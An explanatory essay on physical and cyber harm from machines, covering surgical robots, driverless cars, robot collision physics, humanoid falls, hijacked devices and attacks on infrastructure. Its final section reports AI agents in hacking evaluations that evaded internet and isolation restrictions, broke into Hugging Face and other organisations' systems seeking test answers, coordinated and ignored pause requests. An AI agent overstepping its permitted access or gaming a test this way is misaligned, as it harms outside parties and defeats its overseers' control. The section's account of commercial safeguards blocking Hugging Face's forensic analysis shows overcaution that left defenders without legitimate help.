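The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of problems with medical devices from manufacturers, hospitals and others. In a study published in 2016, Homa Alemzadeh and colleagues analysed the FDA's reports on surgical robots from 2000 to 2013. They found 10,624 reports, including 8,061 of malfunctions, 1,391 of injuries and 144 of deaths.

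The malfunctions included burnt or broken pieces of instruments falling into the patient, electrical sparks, and instruments moving or switching on unexpectedly. Sometimes the surgical team had to restart the robot or finish the operation without it. Most of the malfunctions caused no recorded harm to the patient.

Surgical robots did not necessarily cause the 144 deaths reported in operations that used them. Patients also die in conventional surgery, from bleeding, infection or the disease itself, and a hospital may report such a death because a robot was in use. Alemzadeh and colleagues linked only a handful of the deaths to identified malfunctions such as unexpected movement. They also found that injuries, deaths and switches to another technique were about twice as common per operation in heart, chest, head and neck surgery as in gynaecology and urology, probably more because the operations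 are harder than because the robots differ.

There were about 83 reports of injury or death for every 100,000 robotic surgeries, and the rate stayed fairly steady. Hospitals don't report everything, and many reports contain too little detail to identify a cause, so the robots could have caused much more or much less harm than this rate suggests. To find out whether a robot makes surgery safer, researchers have to compare similar patients who had the same operation with and without one.

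### Driverless cars

A driverless car has no human driver, and the company that runs it is responsible for the driving. Driver assistance steers, brakes and accelerates while a person supervises and must be ready to take over. Many news reports call both "self-driving", although a crash in one is weak evidence of how safe the other is.

The first pedestrian death involving an automated test car occurred in March 2018, when a car that Uber was testing hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. US accident investigators found that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. The safety operator at the wheel had been looking at her phone. The death is evidence about a test programme with a poor system and an inattentive operator.

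Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes involving either kind of system. A report means that the car was involved in a crash, not necessarily that it was at fault. In San Francisco in January 2025, for example, a speeding car ran into a line of stopped vehicles and killed a person in one of them. An empty driverless car belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, was also stopped in the line, so the crash counts as a fatal one involving a driverless car.

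A human driver and a driverless car can also share the fault for an injury. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, as a human driver might have done. But its software had misclassified the collision, so the car then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. She survived with serious injuries.

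Waymo has published the most detailed comparison with human drivers. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at the company compared crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with those of human drivers in the same cities. They reported 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists and 85% fewer that caused a serious injury or death. The last figure is based on very few crashes, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 39% to 99%.

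Setting the benchmark requires some judgement. Waymo has to report even trivial collisions, while human drivers often drive away from theirs without reporting them, so comparing all crashes would make human drivers look too safe. The researchers therefore focus on crashes with injuries, and for the broadest category they raise the human rate to allow for unreported crashes. They also have to compare driving on similar streets, because city driving produces more minor crashes per mile than motorway driving. These choices are defensible, but Waymo's employees made them, and a different adjustment would give a somewhat different percentage.

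Insurance claims provide a partial check and come closer to measuring fault. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re examined liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles. They found two bodily injury claims, compared with about 26 expected from human drivers over the same distance. Waymo took part in this study too, but the figures for human drivers came from Swiss Re's records. Together, the two studies make it likely that Waymo's cars injured far fewer people per mile than human drivers did on similar streets.

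Neither study shows whether the cars kill fewer people. Waymo reported 127 million driverless miles by September 2025. At the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, there would be about 1.4 deaths over that distance. If Waymo's cars were as deadly as human drivers, they would still have about a one-in-four chance of covering it without a death (*e*^−1.4 ≈ 0.25). By the rule of three, a record with no deaths would be compatible with a true rate of up to 2.4 per 100 million miles, more than twice the human rate.

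Fewer serious injuries are indirect evidence of fewer deaths, since the same kinds of crash cause both. But a rare software fault might cause deaths without first causing many injuries. The mileage grows every month, so the uncertainty should shrink unless new software changes the cars so much that the old miles are no longer relevant.

### Repeated mistakes and recalls

The cars in a driverless fleet share their software, so a single flaw can make many of them fail. In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup at an unusual angle, and the software wrongly predicted where the pickup would go. Nobody was hurt. Waymo recalled the software by installing a corrected version across the fleet. In May 2025, it announced another recall, of about 1,200 cars, after a series of low-speed collisions with chains,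 gates and similar barriers.

In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless cars repeatedly drove past stopped school buses in Austin, Texas. American drivers must normally stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop sign, because children may be crossing. The Austin school district counted about twenty cases, including several after Waymo had updated the software to fix the problem. NHTSA opened an investigation after a similar incident in Atlanta, and in December Waymo filed a recall covering more than 3,000 cars.

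None of these cases in Austin injured a child, so they would not appear in a comparison of injury rates. They are still evidence of danger, because the road beside a stopped school bus is usually empty but the law exists for the times when a child is crossing. Waymo has a low injury rate despite this fault because the rate is an average over millions of miles, and stopped school buses are uncommon.

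Recalls also show an advantage of shared software. Engineers can send a working correction to every car within days, while no one can correct all human drivers at once. But a correction may not work, as the Austin cases after the first update showed. Shared software can also cause a different kind of harm by making a whole fleet stop at once.

### Deaths with driver assistance

Many more deaths in official records involve driver assistance than driverless cars, partly because far more cars have driver assistance. In the first data NHTSA released under its reporting order, covering July 2021 to mid-May 2022, manufacturers reported 392 crashes with driver assistance in use, in which six people died. Tesla accounted for 273 of the crashes, but it had many cars with the system on the road, and those cars send data to the company automatically. Other manufacturers may not have learned of some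 of their cars' crashes.

NHTSA later examined 956 crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot was allegedly in use. When it closed that investigation in April 2024, it said at least 13 of the fatal crashes appeared to involve foreseeable driver misuse. Typically, the driver had stopped paying attention and the car hit something an attentive person would have had time to avoid. Tesla had recalled more than two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen the warnings to watch the road, and NHTSA opened a second investigation into whether the new warnings were good enough.

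The word "misuse" puts most of the blame on the driver, as "unsafe behaviour" does on workers in the Korean factories. People find it hard to keep watching a machine that almost always works, and a manufacturer can predict that some drivers will stop watching. That is presumably why NHTSA called the misuse foreseeable.

About 40,000 people a year have died on American roads recently, so the deaths that NHTSA has linked to driver assistance are a very small share of them. That doesn't show whether the systems make driving safer, because manufacturers do not have to report how many miles people drive with the systems switched on. Drivers also tend to use them on motorways, where deaths per mile are lower than on other roads.

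## How badly can a robot injure someone by hitting or falling on them?

A robot arm that would only bruise someone in an open space can kill the same person by pinning them against a wall. Kenji Urada died because a robot pinned him against another machine, and in just over half of the Korean accidents a robot trapped or crushed part of someone's body.

How badly someone is hurt also depends on the robot's mass and speed, the part of the body it hits and the area of contact. A fairly simple model relates these factors.

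### The physics of a collision

*Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) derives the usual collision model step by step. The model treats the robot and the part of the body it hits as two masses, *m*ᵣ and *m*ₕ, joined by a spring of stiffness *k* that represents the flesh and bone. The robot arrives at speed *v*, and the spring compresses until both masses are moving at the same speed, which is when the force *F* on the body is greatest.

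Total momentum stays the same throughout, so the shared speed is *m*ᵣ*v*/(*m*ᵣ + *m*ₕ). The two masses then have less kinetic energy than the robot brought, and the missing amount is ½*μv*², where

*μ* = *m*ᵣ*m*ₕ/(*m*ᵣ + *m*ₕ)

All of that energy is now in the spring. A spring under a force *F* stores *F*²/2*k*, so the greatest force is

***F* = *v*√(*μk*)**

The reduced mass, *μ*, is always smaller than either mass. If a two-tonne robot hits a head of about 5 kg that is free to move, *μ* is just under 5 kg, and adding ten more tonnes to the robot would barely change the force. But if the head is against a wall, it can't recoil, and *μ* becomes the mass of the robot.

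The robot's mass here means its effective mass, the part that resists being slowed at the point of contact. It varies with the arm's position and the direction of the blow.

### Crash tests with robots

Researchers at the German Aerospace Center tested a prediction that had surprised them, that a very heavy robot would hit a head that is free to move hardly any harder than a moderately heavy one would. *Requirements for Safe Robots* (Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger, 2009) describes the experiments. At a crash-test laboratory of the German Automobile Club, the researchers drove a 14 kg lightweight arm into a standard car-crash dummy at up to 2 metres a second, a fast walking pace. They then used a simplified dummy head to test three industrial robots weighing 54, 235 and 2,350 kg.

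The main measure was the Head Injury Criterion, which car makers use. It takes the head's average acceleration over a short interval, in multiples of gravity, raises it to the power 2.5 and multiplies that by the interval's length in seconds. The score is the highest result for any interval. European car testers associate a score of 650 with a 5% risk of serious head injury.

At speeds up to 2 metres a second, every robot scored in the "very low" injury band. The 235 kg and 2,350 kg robots scored similarly at the same speed, as the model predicts. At 3.7 metres a second, the largest robot scored only 246. The researchers compare being hit by a very large robot to running into a wall at the same speed, which hurts but rarely kills at walking pace.

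The team also had the lightweight arm hit a human volunteer at up to 2.7 metres a second on the chest, abdomen and shoulder, and up to 1.5 metres a second on the head. The volunteer was not injured.

Making the arm react to the collision didn't reduce the dummy's scores. The blow to the head was over in 6 to 10 milliseconds, before the motors could remove much of the arm's energy. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) likewise reports that robots that stop when they detect contact react too slowly to reduce the first peak of force. Soft padding did help, because it acts from the first moment of contact.

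These results are less reassuring than they seem. The Head Injury Criterion was meant for life-threatening injuries in cars, so a person with a very low score can still have a broken jaw. In simulations that used the stiffest published values for bone, a heavy robot moving at only 0.5 to 1 metre a second could break most of the facial bones studied, though not the forehead.

The team also had to revise its 2009 view that free impacts to the chest were less dangerous than those to the head. *The "DLR Crash Report"*, by Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues, described tests in which heavy robots moving at about 4 metres a second hit a full dummy and compressed its chest to a potentially lethal depth, although nothing stood behind it. The trunk is heavy and slow to move away, so the robot pressed on it for more than 150 milliseconds, compared with about 5 for the head. A free impact at walking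 pace is therefore unlikely to kill, but an industrial robot at full speed can kill a person even when nothing is behind them.

### When the person cannot move away

The robot's mass matters a great deal when the person is pinned. The table gives the forces Haddadin and colleagues calculated for a head trapped against something rigid, if each robot hits the head at 2 metres a second and brakes as hard as it can.

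| Weight of robot | Force on upper jaw | Force on forehead |
|---|---|---|
| 14 kg | 1,200 N | 3,500 N |
| 54 kg | 2,200 N | 6,900 N |
| 235 kg | 5,100 N | 16,300 N |
| 2,350 kg | 23,600 N | 86,300 N |

A newton (N) is roughly the weight of a small apple. The upper jaw breaks at about 660 N, so all four robots would break it. All but the lightest would also fracture the forehead. The largest forces are theoretical, because the bone would break long before the force got that high.

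The forces in the table fit the formula well. The largest robot had about 156 times the effective mass of the 54 kg one, and its force on the forehead was 12.5 times as great, which is the square root of 156. The team estimated that a free head hitting an immovable surface at the same speed would experience only about 4,400 N, so trapping the head multiplies the force from the largest robot by about twenty.

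The energies differ even more between a free head and a trapped one. At 2 metres a second, the largest robot carries about 3,700 joules. A free head absorbs about 10 joules before it moves away, but a trapped head is exposed to the full amount. Haddadin and colleagues conclude that a heavy robot can kill a person whose head or chest is trapped.

A robot can also crush someone slowly. When an arm is almost straight, turning its joints slightly moves the tip only a little but with very large force, much as a person can hold a heavy door shut with a locked elbow. In one simulation, this could have broken a trapped person's upper jaw, even with the lightweight arm. Contact detection works much better here than in a fast blow, because the force builds slowly enough for the robot to reverse. In a test of the slow squeeze on a dummy's chest, the compression stayed within tolerable limits even without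 contact detection.

### How fast may a robot move near people?

In 2006, the international standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, allowed people to work beside a robot if it met one of three limits: a tool speed of at most 0.25 metres a second, power of at most 80 watts, or force of at most 150 N. Haddadin and colleagues argued that these limits were stricter than necessary for blunt impacts and did not appear to be based on how people get injured.

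ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification published in 2016, based its limits for robot contact on pain. Researchers at the University of Mainz had pressed slowly on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults until the pressure began to hurt. Pain normally begins well before injury, so limits based on pain leave a margin of safety, although results from healthy adults may be a poor guide to frail people and small children.

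The specification turns these limits into a speed by rearranging the collision formula:

***v* = *F*/√(*μk*)**

*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) gives the ISO/TS 15066 values for the chest as a maximum allowed force of 140 N, a stiffness of 25 N per millimetre and an effective mass of 40 kg. The force limit doubles to 280 N for a brief blow to someone who can move away.

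Suppose an arm weighing 23.9 kg, with nothing in its grip, hits a person's chest. The specification counts half the arm's moving weight, or 11.95 kg, as its effective mass. The calculation is then:

- *μ* = (40 × 11.95)/(40 + 11.95) ≈ 9.2 kg
- √(*μk*) = √(9.2 × 25,000) ≈ 480
- *v* = 280/480 ≈ 0.58 metres a second

The arm must also stay within a pressure limit, which is 240 N per square centimetre for a brief blow to the chest. If the arm touches the chest over one square centimetre, the allowed force is 240 N and the allowed speed falls to 0.50 metres a second. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) reaches the same figure for this arm. With a screwdriver whose tip covers a tenth of a square centimetre, the allowed speed would be 0.05 metres a second.

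If the chest is against a wall, *μ* rises to 11.95 kg and the doubling no longer applies. The permitted speed falls to 120/√(11.95 × 25,000), or about 0.22 metres a second, less than half the limit for a person who can move.

The 2025 revision of ISO 10218 includes the specification's limits unchanged, in an annex to the part about installing robots. It also stops calling robots themselves "collaborative" and applies the term only to particular uses of them. This makes sense, since an otherwise gentle arm becomes dangerous when it is fitted with a knife.

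Zanella and colleagues think the method may let a robot move too fast when a person is pinned, because it lowers the force limit but still treats the body part as free to recoil. For the chest in this example, it allows 0.25 metres a second instead of 0.22, a small difference because the chest is already heavy. The error is larger for the neck, arms and hands. In *ISO/TS 15066: How Different Interpretations Affect Risk Assessment*, Kirschner and colleagues (2022) found four possible ways to read the rules for a short, hard blow to a pinned body part. Such a blow fits neither of the specification's two categories, because it is too brief for one and the person is too confined for the other.

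In other situations the method is stricter than it needs to be. If a robot can't detect which part of the body it might hit, its speed has to be set as if it would hit the face. For one common lightweight arm, Zanella and colleagues calculate a limit of 0.15 metres a second, or 0.10 if the person might be trapped. Better equipment can safely allow higher speeds. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) measured collisions with padded robots and found that a soft cover wired to the emergency stop allowed 0.45 metres a second where the specification prescribed 0.13. Factories therefore have a commercial reason to measure forces rather than rely on the formula, and the measurements may well be more accurate too.

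### Humanoids that fall

An emergency stop that cuts the power to an industrial arm normally engages its brakes and holds it still, which protects people nearby. A humanoid robot has to keep adjusting its motors to balance on two legs, so cutting its power can make it fall, possibly onto someone.

Take a humanoid that weighs 70 kg and whose centre of mass drops 0.9 metres as it falls. The energy released is

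70 kg × 9.81 m/s² × 0.9 m ≈ 620 joules

That is more than 500 times the energy the chest absorbs in the permitted contact at 0.50 metres a second. Haddadin and colleagues cite tests in which cadaver skulls usually survived drops with less than 50 joules and fractured between 50 and 100. A tenth of the humanoid's energy could therefore fracture a skull.

Energy alone doesn't predict the injury, though. The 2,350 kg industrial robot carried six times as much energy as the falling humanoid, but did little harm to a head that was free to move. Much of a humanoid's energy would likewise go into the floor, its own joints and moving the person it hit. The contact area also matters, since the same energy may cause no pain if it comes from a foam ball but pierce the skin if it comes from a needle.

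The injury also depends on how far the robot has fallen when it hits someone. If the humanoid topples stiffly and touches a standing person after tilting 30 degrees, its centre of mass has dropped only about 12 centimetres and released some 80 joules. The robot would hit someone already on the floor near the end of its fall, and that person would have nowhere to move, like a person pinned by an industrial arm. A standing person may also be knocked over and hit their head on the floor. The cadaver heads that fractured had fallen one or two metres, about the height of an adult's head.

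In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), Rodney Brooks, a roboticist whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and other robots, warned people to stay at least three metres from a full-size walking robot. He explains that a humanoid about to fall drives its legs hard to recover its balance. If it fails, its fast-moving legs can strike anyone nearby. When a reader suggested switching off the motors at that point, Brooks compared the result to "an axe falling on you", because the limbs would keep their energy.

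He also warns against judging full-size humanoids by the half-size ones that people stand beside at demonstrations. Doubling every dimension of a robot makes it eight times as heavy, and he estimates that it needs eight times the energy. That estimate is too low for a fall, which would release sixteen times as much energy because the centre of mass also starts twice as high. A half-size copy of the 70 kg machine would therefore release only about 39 joules.

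Brooks gives no calculation for his three-metre distance. A robot 1.8 metres tall would reach about 1.8 metres if it fell flat, and further if it stumbled first or had its arms out, so three metres seems a reasonable precaution. He has a commercial interest in robots that don't walk, but that doesn't change how far a falling robot would reach.

### Allegations and injuries

Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the American humanoid robot maker Figure AI, sued the company in California federal court on 21 November 2025. He says he warned executives that Figure's robots "were powerful enough to fracture a human skull" (Ngo, 2025, *Engineer says he was fired*). He also claims that a malfunctioning robot cut a quarter-inch-deep gash in a steel refrigerator door (The Rundown Robotics). Gruendel says Figure fired him in September, days after his most direct complaints. The company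 denies wrongdoing and says it fired him for poor performance (Notebookcheck, *Whistleblower lawsuit claims Figure AI robots have the strength to fracture skulls*).

The claim about skulls is physically plausible. Haddadin and colleagues cite evidence that 2,000 to 3,000 N over a small area can fracture the forehead, and they calculate that a 14 kg arm hitting a trapped head would exceed that force. But many machines can fracture a skull, so the claim's plausibility is weak evidence about Figure's robots in particular. If the gash happened as Gruendel says, a hard edge or fingertip concentrated a large force on a small area. We can't infer the force on a person from the gash, because a person is softer than a steel door and might be free to move.

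Brooks says he was standing much too close to Digit, a humanoid made by Agility Robotics, when it fell a few years ago, and he has not gone near a walking one since. No injury is documented from that fall or from the refrigerator incident, and the American studies of workplace deaths and severe injuries do not count humanoids separately. This gap in the records is poor evidence that humanoids are safe to stand beside, since most demonstrations keep people at a distance.

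### A standard for robots that balance

Existing standards don't adequately cover factory robots that can fall over. According to a proposal for a new standard, published by BSI, the British standards body, ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of a robot moving around, the standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing robots, and the standard for service robots does not apply to industry.

The new standard, ISO 25785-1, would cover robots that need active control to stay balanced, whether on legs or wheels. By June 2026, it was a committee draft, and national standards bodies were commenting on it. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, from Novanta, a company that takes part in the work, describes a three-year timetable that began in July 2025. If that holds, the standard will appear around mid-2028.

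ISO says its draft standard covers only robots in workplaces that keep the public out, and excludes those whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control. A second part will cover how companies install and use the robots. A humanoid that helps an elderly person out of bed would be outside the new standard altogether, although it would have to work within centimetres of a frail person who may be unable to move away.

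## What could happen if machines are hijacked or act outside their instructions?

In the accidents described so far, nobody wanted a machine to hurt anyone. Someone who hijacks a machine may want just that.

Reports of hacked machines often group together three kinds of events that are very different as evidence: researchers demonstrating a flaw on a machine they own, intruders taking over someone else's machine, and intrusions that injure someone. Demonstrations are common and show what an intruder could make a machine do. Real attacks on machines that move or control something physical are much rarer, and attacks with confirmed injuries are rarer still.

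### Cars, vacuum cleaners and humanoids

In the best-known demonstration, in July 2015, security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee over the internet while a *Wired* reporter was driving it on a highway near St Louis. They turned on the wipers and the radio, then disabled the accelerator, and the Jeep slowed to a crawl in traffic. Later, at low speed, they disabled the brakes and the car slid into a ditch. They could turn the steering wheel only when the Jeep was in reverse. The reporter had agreed to take part and was not hurt.

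Miller and Valasek estimated that as many as 471,000 vehicles were open to the same attack. Other Chrysler, Dodge and Ram models used the same system and might also be vulnerable, according to CERT Coordination Center's *Fiat Chrysler Automobiles UConnect allows a vehicle to be remotely controlled* (2015). The manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles in the United States. If Munroe's figure of ten million moving cars is right, about one American car in 25 is moving at an average moment, which would be roughly 56,000 of the recalled vehicles.

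Nobody has shown that an attack on all the affected vehicles at once was possible, though it could have been a national disaster. Miller and Valasek demonstrated control of a single car, of a model they had studied for a long time. The Christian Science Monitor's *Fiat Chrysler recalls 1.4 million Dodge, Jeep, Ram vehicles over hacking concerns* quotes the company as saying that no unlawful remote hack of its vehicles had ever happened in the real world. Fortune (2015) reported that the company still knew of no injuries when it recalled another 7,810 vehicles that September. A manufacturer might not recognise one crash caused by hacking among thousands of ordinary ones, but it would very likely notice a few hundred on the same afternoon.

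Over a few days in 2024, someone took over Ecovacs Deebot X2 robot vacuums in several American cities, drove them around and shouted obscenities through their speakers, according to ABC News' *Hackers take control of robot vacuums in multiple cities, yell racial slurs* (2024). One chased a dog around a home in Los Angeles. Another, in El Paso, repeated racial slurs until its owners unplugged it. The total number of hacked vacuums is unclear, according to Tom's Guide's *Hackers hijack Ecovacs robot vacuums to shout racial slurs and chase pets*, and so is the number the attacker could have reached.

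A robot vacuum cleaner can do little harm by hitting someone. If it weighs 5 kg and moves at 0.3 metres a second, it carries about a quarter of a joule, and the skulls in the cadaver tests fractured at 50 joules or more. It could still trip somebody at the top of the stairs. The victims seem to have minded the intrusion more than any physical danger. One owner said he had kept the robot, which has a camera, in the room where his young children showered.

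Robots made by Unitree, a Chinese company, could do more damage. On 20 September 2025, two security researchers disclosed a flaw that gave an intruder complete control of its G1 and H1 humanoids and its Go2 and B2 four-legged robots. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* reports their warning that one infected robot could take over others nearby without anyone's help. The flaw worked over Bluetooth, so an attacker or an infected robot would have to be close to another robot to take it over. TechRadar's *Calm down everyone* notes that how far the infection spread would depend on how owners set up and update their robots.

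An intruder could hurt someone standing beside a humanoid just by making it fall. The H1 weighs about 47 kg, so its fall would release about 415 joules, two-thirds as much as that of the 70 kg robot in the earlier example. The B2 may be more dangerous. It weighs about 60 kg, and Unitree advertises a top speed of about 6 metres a second, at which it would hit someone's legs with nearly 1,100 joules of kinetic energy.

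Both calculations describe what the robots are capable of. GCVE's *Unitree Multiple Robotic Products Command Injection* (2025), an entry in a public register of software flaws, lists the evidence for exploitation as a proof of concept. This means that somebody has shown the attack works, but there is no record of anyone using it on a victim.

### The pagers in Lebanon

On 17 September 2024, thousands of pagers exploded at the same time across Lebanon and parts of Syria. Most belonged to members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group and political party, and they went off wherever their owners were, including in grocery shops. The Lebanese health ministry first reported at least 12 deaths and 2,800 injuries (Human Rights Watch, 2024). The dead included two children and two health workers.

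Hand-held radios exploded the next day. In a statement published by the UN's human rights office (OHCHR, 2024), independent experts said the explosions on both days killed at least 32 people and injured 3,250, including about 500 with severe eye injuries. The New Arab's *One year after deadly pager blasts, Hezbollah is still reeling* (2025) reported at least 42 dead and more than 3,500 wounded. Israel's prime minister confirmed in November 2024 that he had approved the operation.

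Amnesty International UK concluded that someone had probably hidden a small explosive charge in a modified batch of pagers before they reached Hezbollah. The remote signal only set off those charges. The attack looks like the mass hijacking of a harmless consumer device, and in the first hours some people thought hackers had made the batteries overheat. But an overheating battery burns, and these wounds were consistent with high explosives.

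A security source told Amnesty that Hezbollah had ordered about 5,000 of the pagers. If all of them were in use, the first day's explosions injured more than one person for every two pagers. The rate was high because people carry pagers on their bodies or lift them to their faces to read them, so nearly every charge exploded close to someone.

Munroe's estimate that a phone could at most bruise its owner's toe still holds for a phone that has not been tampered with. The attack in Lebanon required no new technology, but it required physical access to the devices before delivery. Any estimate of what existing machines could do has to assume that they contain what their makers say they contain, and that assumption was false for Hezbollah's pagers.

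### From a network intrusion to an explosion

Industrial control systems run boilers, refineries, dams and other machinery that holds far more energy than a car or a humanoid robot. But an intruder on a plant's network is usually several steps away from hurting anyone.

Intruders trying to damage a steam boiler at a heating plant often begin in the office network, where staff read their email. A well-designed plant keeps its control system on a separate network, which they must also break into. They can then send commands to the controllers that open fuel valves and run pumps, but they still have to work out which commands would overheat that particular boiler, since most wrong commands only stop it.

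If the pressure does start to rise, a safety instrumented system shuts the boiler down. Purdue cyberTAP, a university cybersecurity programme, explains that this is a separate set of sensors and controllers that plays no part in daily operation and responds only to dangerous conditions. If the safety system fails too, a spring-loaded valve opens at a fixed pressure and lets out steam without a computer. The operators can also notice the problem and take over by hand.

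If four independent layers each stopped nine attacks in ten, only one attack in 10,000 would get through all of them. A determined attacker has better odds than that, because the same stolen password may open two of the layers, and someone who fails can learn from the attempt and try again. The spring-loaded valve is the most reassuring part of the design because nobody can reach it over a network.

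Attackers can break machinery from a distance. Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010, is thought to have wrecked about a thousand centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant while the plant's operators saw normal readings. There were no confirmed injuries.

The attack that came closest to removing the protection for people took place in August 2017 at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The attackers reached the controllers of the plant's safety system and tried to reprogram them. According to *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022), an American defence analysis, the new code failed the controllers' check, and the safety system shut the plant down safely. The shutdown led to an investigation, which found the malicious software.

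Schneider Electric, which makes the safety system, later confirmed that the software could run unauthorised programs on its devices, according to Fox Business' *Hack at Saudi Petrochemical Plant Compromised a Safety Shut-Off System*. Nobody was hurt. Trend Micro's *TRITON Wielding Its Trident* suggests that the attackers may have caused the shutdown by accident while still exploring. If so, they lost their access because of a mistake, and we can't tell how much further they would have gone.

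Disabling a safety system can lead to an explosion only if the plant also enters a dangerous state, through a second attack or an ordinary fault. In Leveson and Thomas's terms, the attackers were preparing the first kind of unsafe command, the failure to issue a needed stop. The case is worse than a typical intrusion because few people have an innocent or merely commercial reason to switch off the system that keeps a refinery from exploding. American prosecutors announced charges against an employee of a Russian government research institute in March 2022, so Purdue cyberTAP's description of the attack as completely unsolved is no longer quite right.

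### Heat, water and power since 2024

Attackers can also do harm by stopping a service. In January 2024, a cyberattack on a heating company in Lviv, Ukraine, left people without heat in freezing weather. According to CyberScoop, the security company Dragos attributed the attack to a malicious program that can send commands to industrial equipment, and said more than 600 apartment buildings had no heat for two days. Ukraine's security service gave The Record a much lower figure, "more than 600 households".

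Six hundred households might be 1,500 people, while 600 apartment buildings could house tens of thousands. Dragos's figure of 600 buildings seems more likely, because district heating serves whole buildings and local media placed the outage in Sykhiv, a district of about 100,000 people. The security service also had a reason to play down a successful attack in wartime. No deaths are known, although long losses of heat and power do kill people.

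University of Toronto Magazine had imagined attackers opening a dam. On 7 April 2025, attackers took over the controls of a dam in Bremanger, on Norway's west coast, and released 500 litres of water a second for about four hours. The total was about 7.2 million litres, or roughly three Olympic swimming pools. ArcticToday reports that no one was injured, and that in August the head of Norway's security police blamed Russian hackers.

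The defences did little to limit the harm. According to The Record's *Norway police believe pro-Russian hackers were behind April dam sabotage*, water ran until the operators regained control, and they didn't notice the attack for most of that time. Tom's Hardware explains that people were safe because the river was far below its flood capacity and the dam mainly served a fish farm. A four-hour release from a large dam above a town could have been far more dangerous, though a large dam would probably also have better protection and staff on duty.

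The most ambitious of the recent attacks took place in Poland on 29 December 2025. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency team, describes coordinated attacks on more than 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a power plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. The report compares the attacks to arson because the attackers demanded nothing and wanted only to destroy. They chose a time of snowstorms and low temperatures.

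*Cyberattacks Disrupt Communications at Wind, Solar, and Heat Facilities in Poland* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the attackers cut communications with the wind and solar farms, but the turbines and panels kept producing power. Heat supply also continued. *Poland’s energy control systems were breached through exposed VPN access* (Help Net Security, 2026) likewise reports that the attack failed to affect generation or distribution. A wind turbine can turn without a connection to head office, so losing the network does not by itself stop the power.

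In August, CERT Polska (2026) disclosed that the attackers had also targeted a second heat and power plant in December. An investigation lasting more than three months had uncovered the attack. Public lists of attacks on power plants and dams are therefore probably incomplete, especially for attacks that failed, though an attack that injured people would be harder to keep secret.

### AI agents that broke into real systems

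An AI agent can exceed its authority without being hijacked. OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, all disclosed such cases in the summer of 2026. In each case, agents were asked to solve a hacking challenge as a test, with some or all of the usual safeguards off, and they attacked outsiders' computers.

OpenAI's case was the largest. In July, OpenAI was testing how well several models, some of them unreleased, could break into software. Many of the agents were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around both restrictions, then broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test.

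Hugging Face, the victim, published the first account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on 16 July. It reported that an intruder had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and that there was no sign of tampering with the public models. The company was still checking whether the intruder had reached customers' data, and it didn't yet know whose AI had attacked it. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July. It later confirmed that they had taken limited private data and copied some private test material into a public dataset. They had also taken control of an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing company. Hugging Face had to rebuild servers and replace credentials, but the harm was to data and computers, and nobody was physically hurt.

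Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's later analysis, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI's account of the cause supports him. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed during the attack were among those 198. Agents that could not solve a task kept looking for other ways to pass. Most already had the answer the test asked for, but had read online that the grader would also check how they found it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so the break-in could not have raised their scores.

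The agents also coordinated, leaving messages for one another on a shared OpenAI server, passing on stolen credentials and dividing up the work. When one asked the rest to hold off while it prepared its next step, others waited, though some agents ignored requests to pause and got in each other's way. This is closer to the coordination in robot-revolt stories than a faulty update that stops many machines at once is, because the agents exchanged information and adjusted to it. Their coordination didn't require hostility or a shared plan to harm anyone.

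OpenAI was slow to understand what was happening. Its timeline dates the first unauthorised message to 12 May. In late May, a team at the company saw signs of the messages and of forbidden internet access, but the people who handled a related security incident in July didn't know how significant those signs were. The independent research organisations METR and Redwood Research later examined the attack, but OpenAI asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July, as Fortune (2026) points out. The account of how the behaviour began, and how agents then gained control of part of OpenAI's own research network by 19 July, therefore comes mainly from OpenAI, which worked with the security firm CrowdStrike.

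Hugging Face tried to use language models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder, but the safeguards on the first commercial models it tried blocked the requests, because they couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone planning one. The company switched to a model it could run on its own computers, and finished in hours what it says would usually take days.

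OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The models had been told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a contractor.

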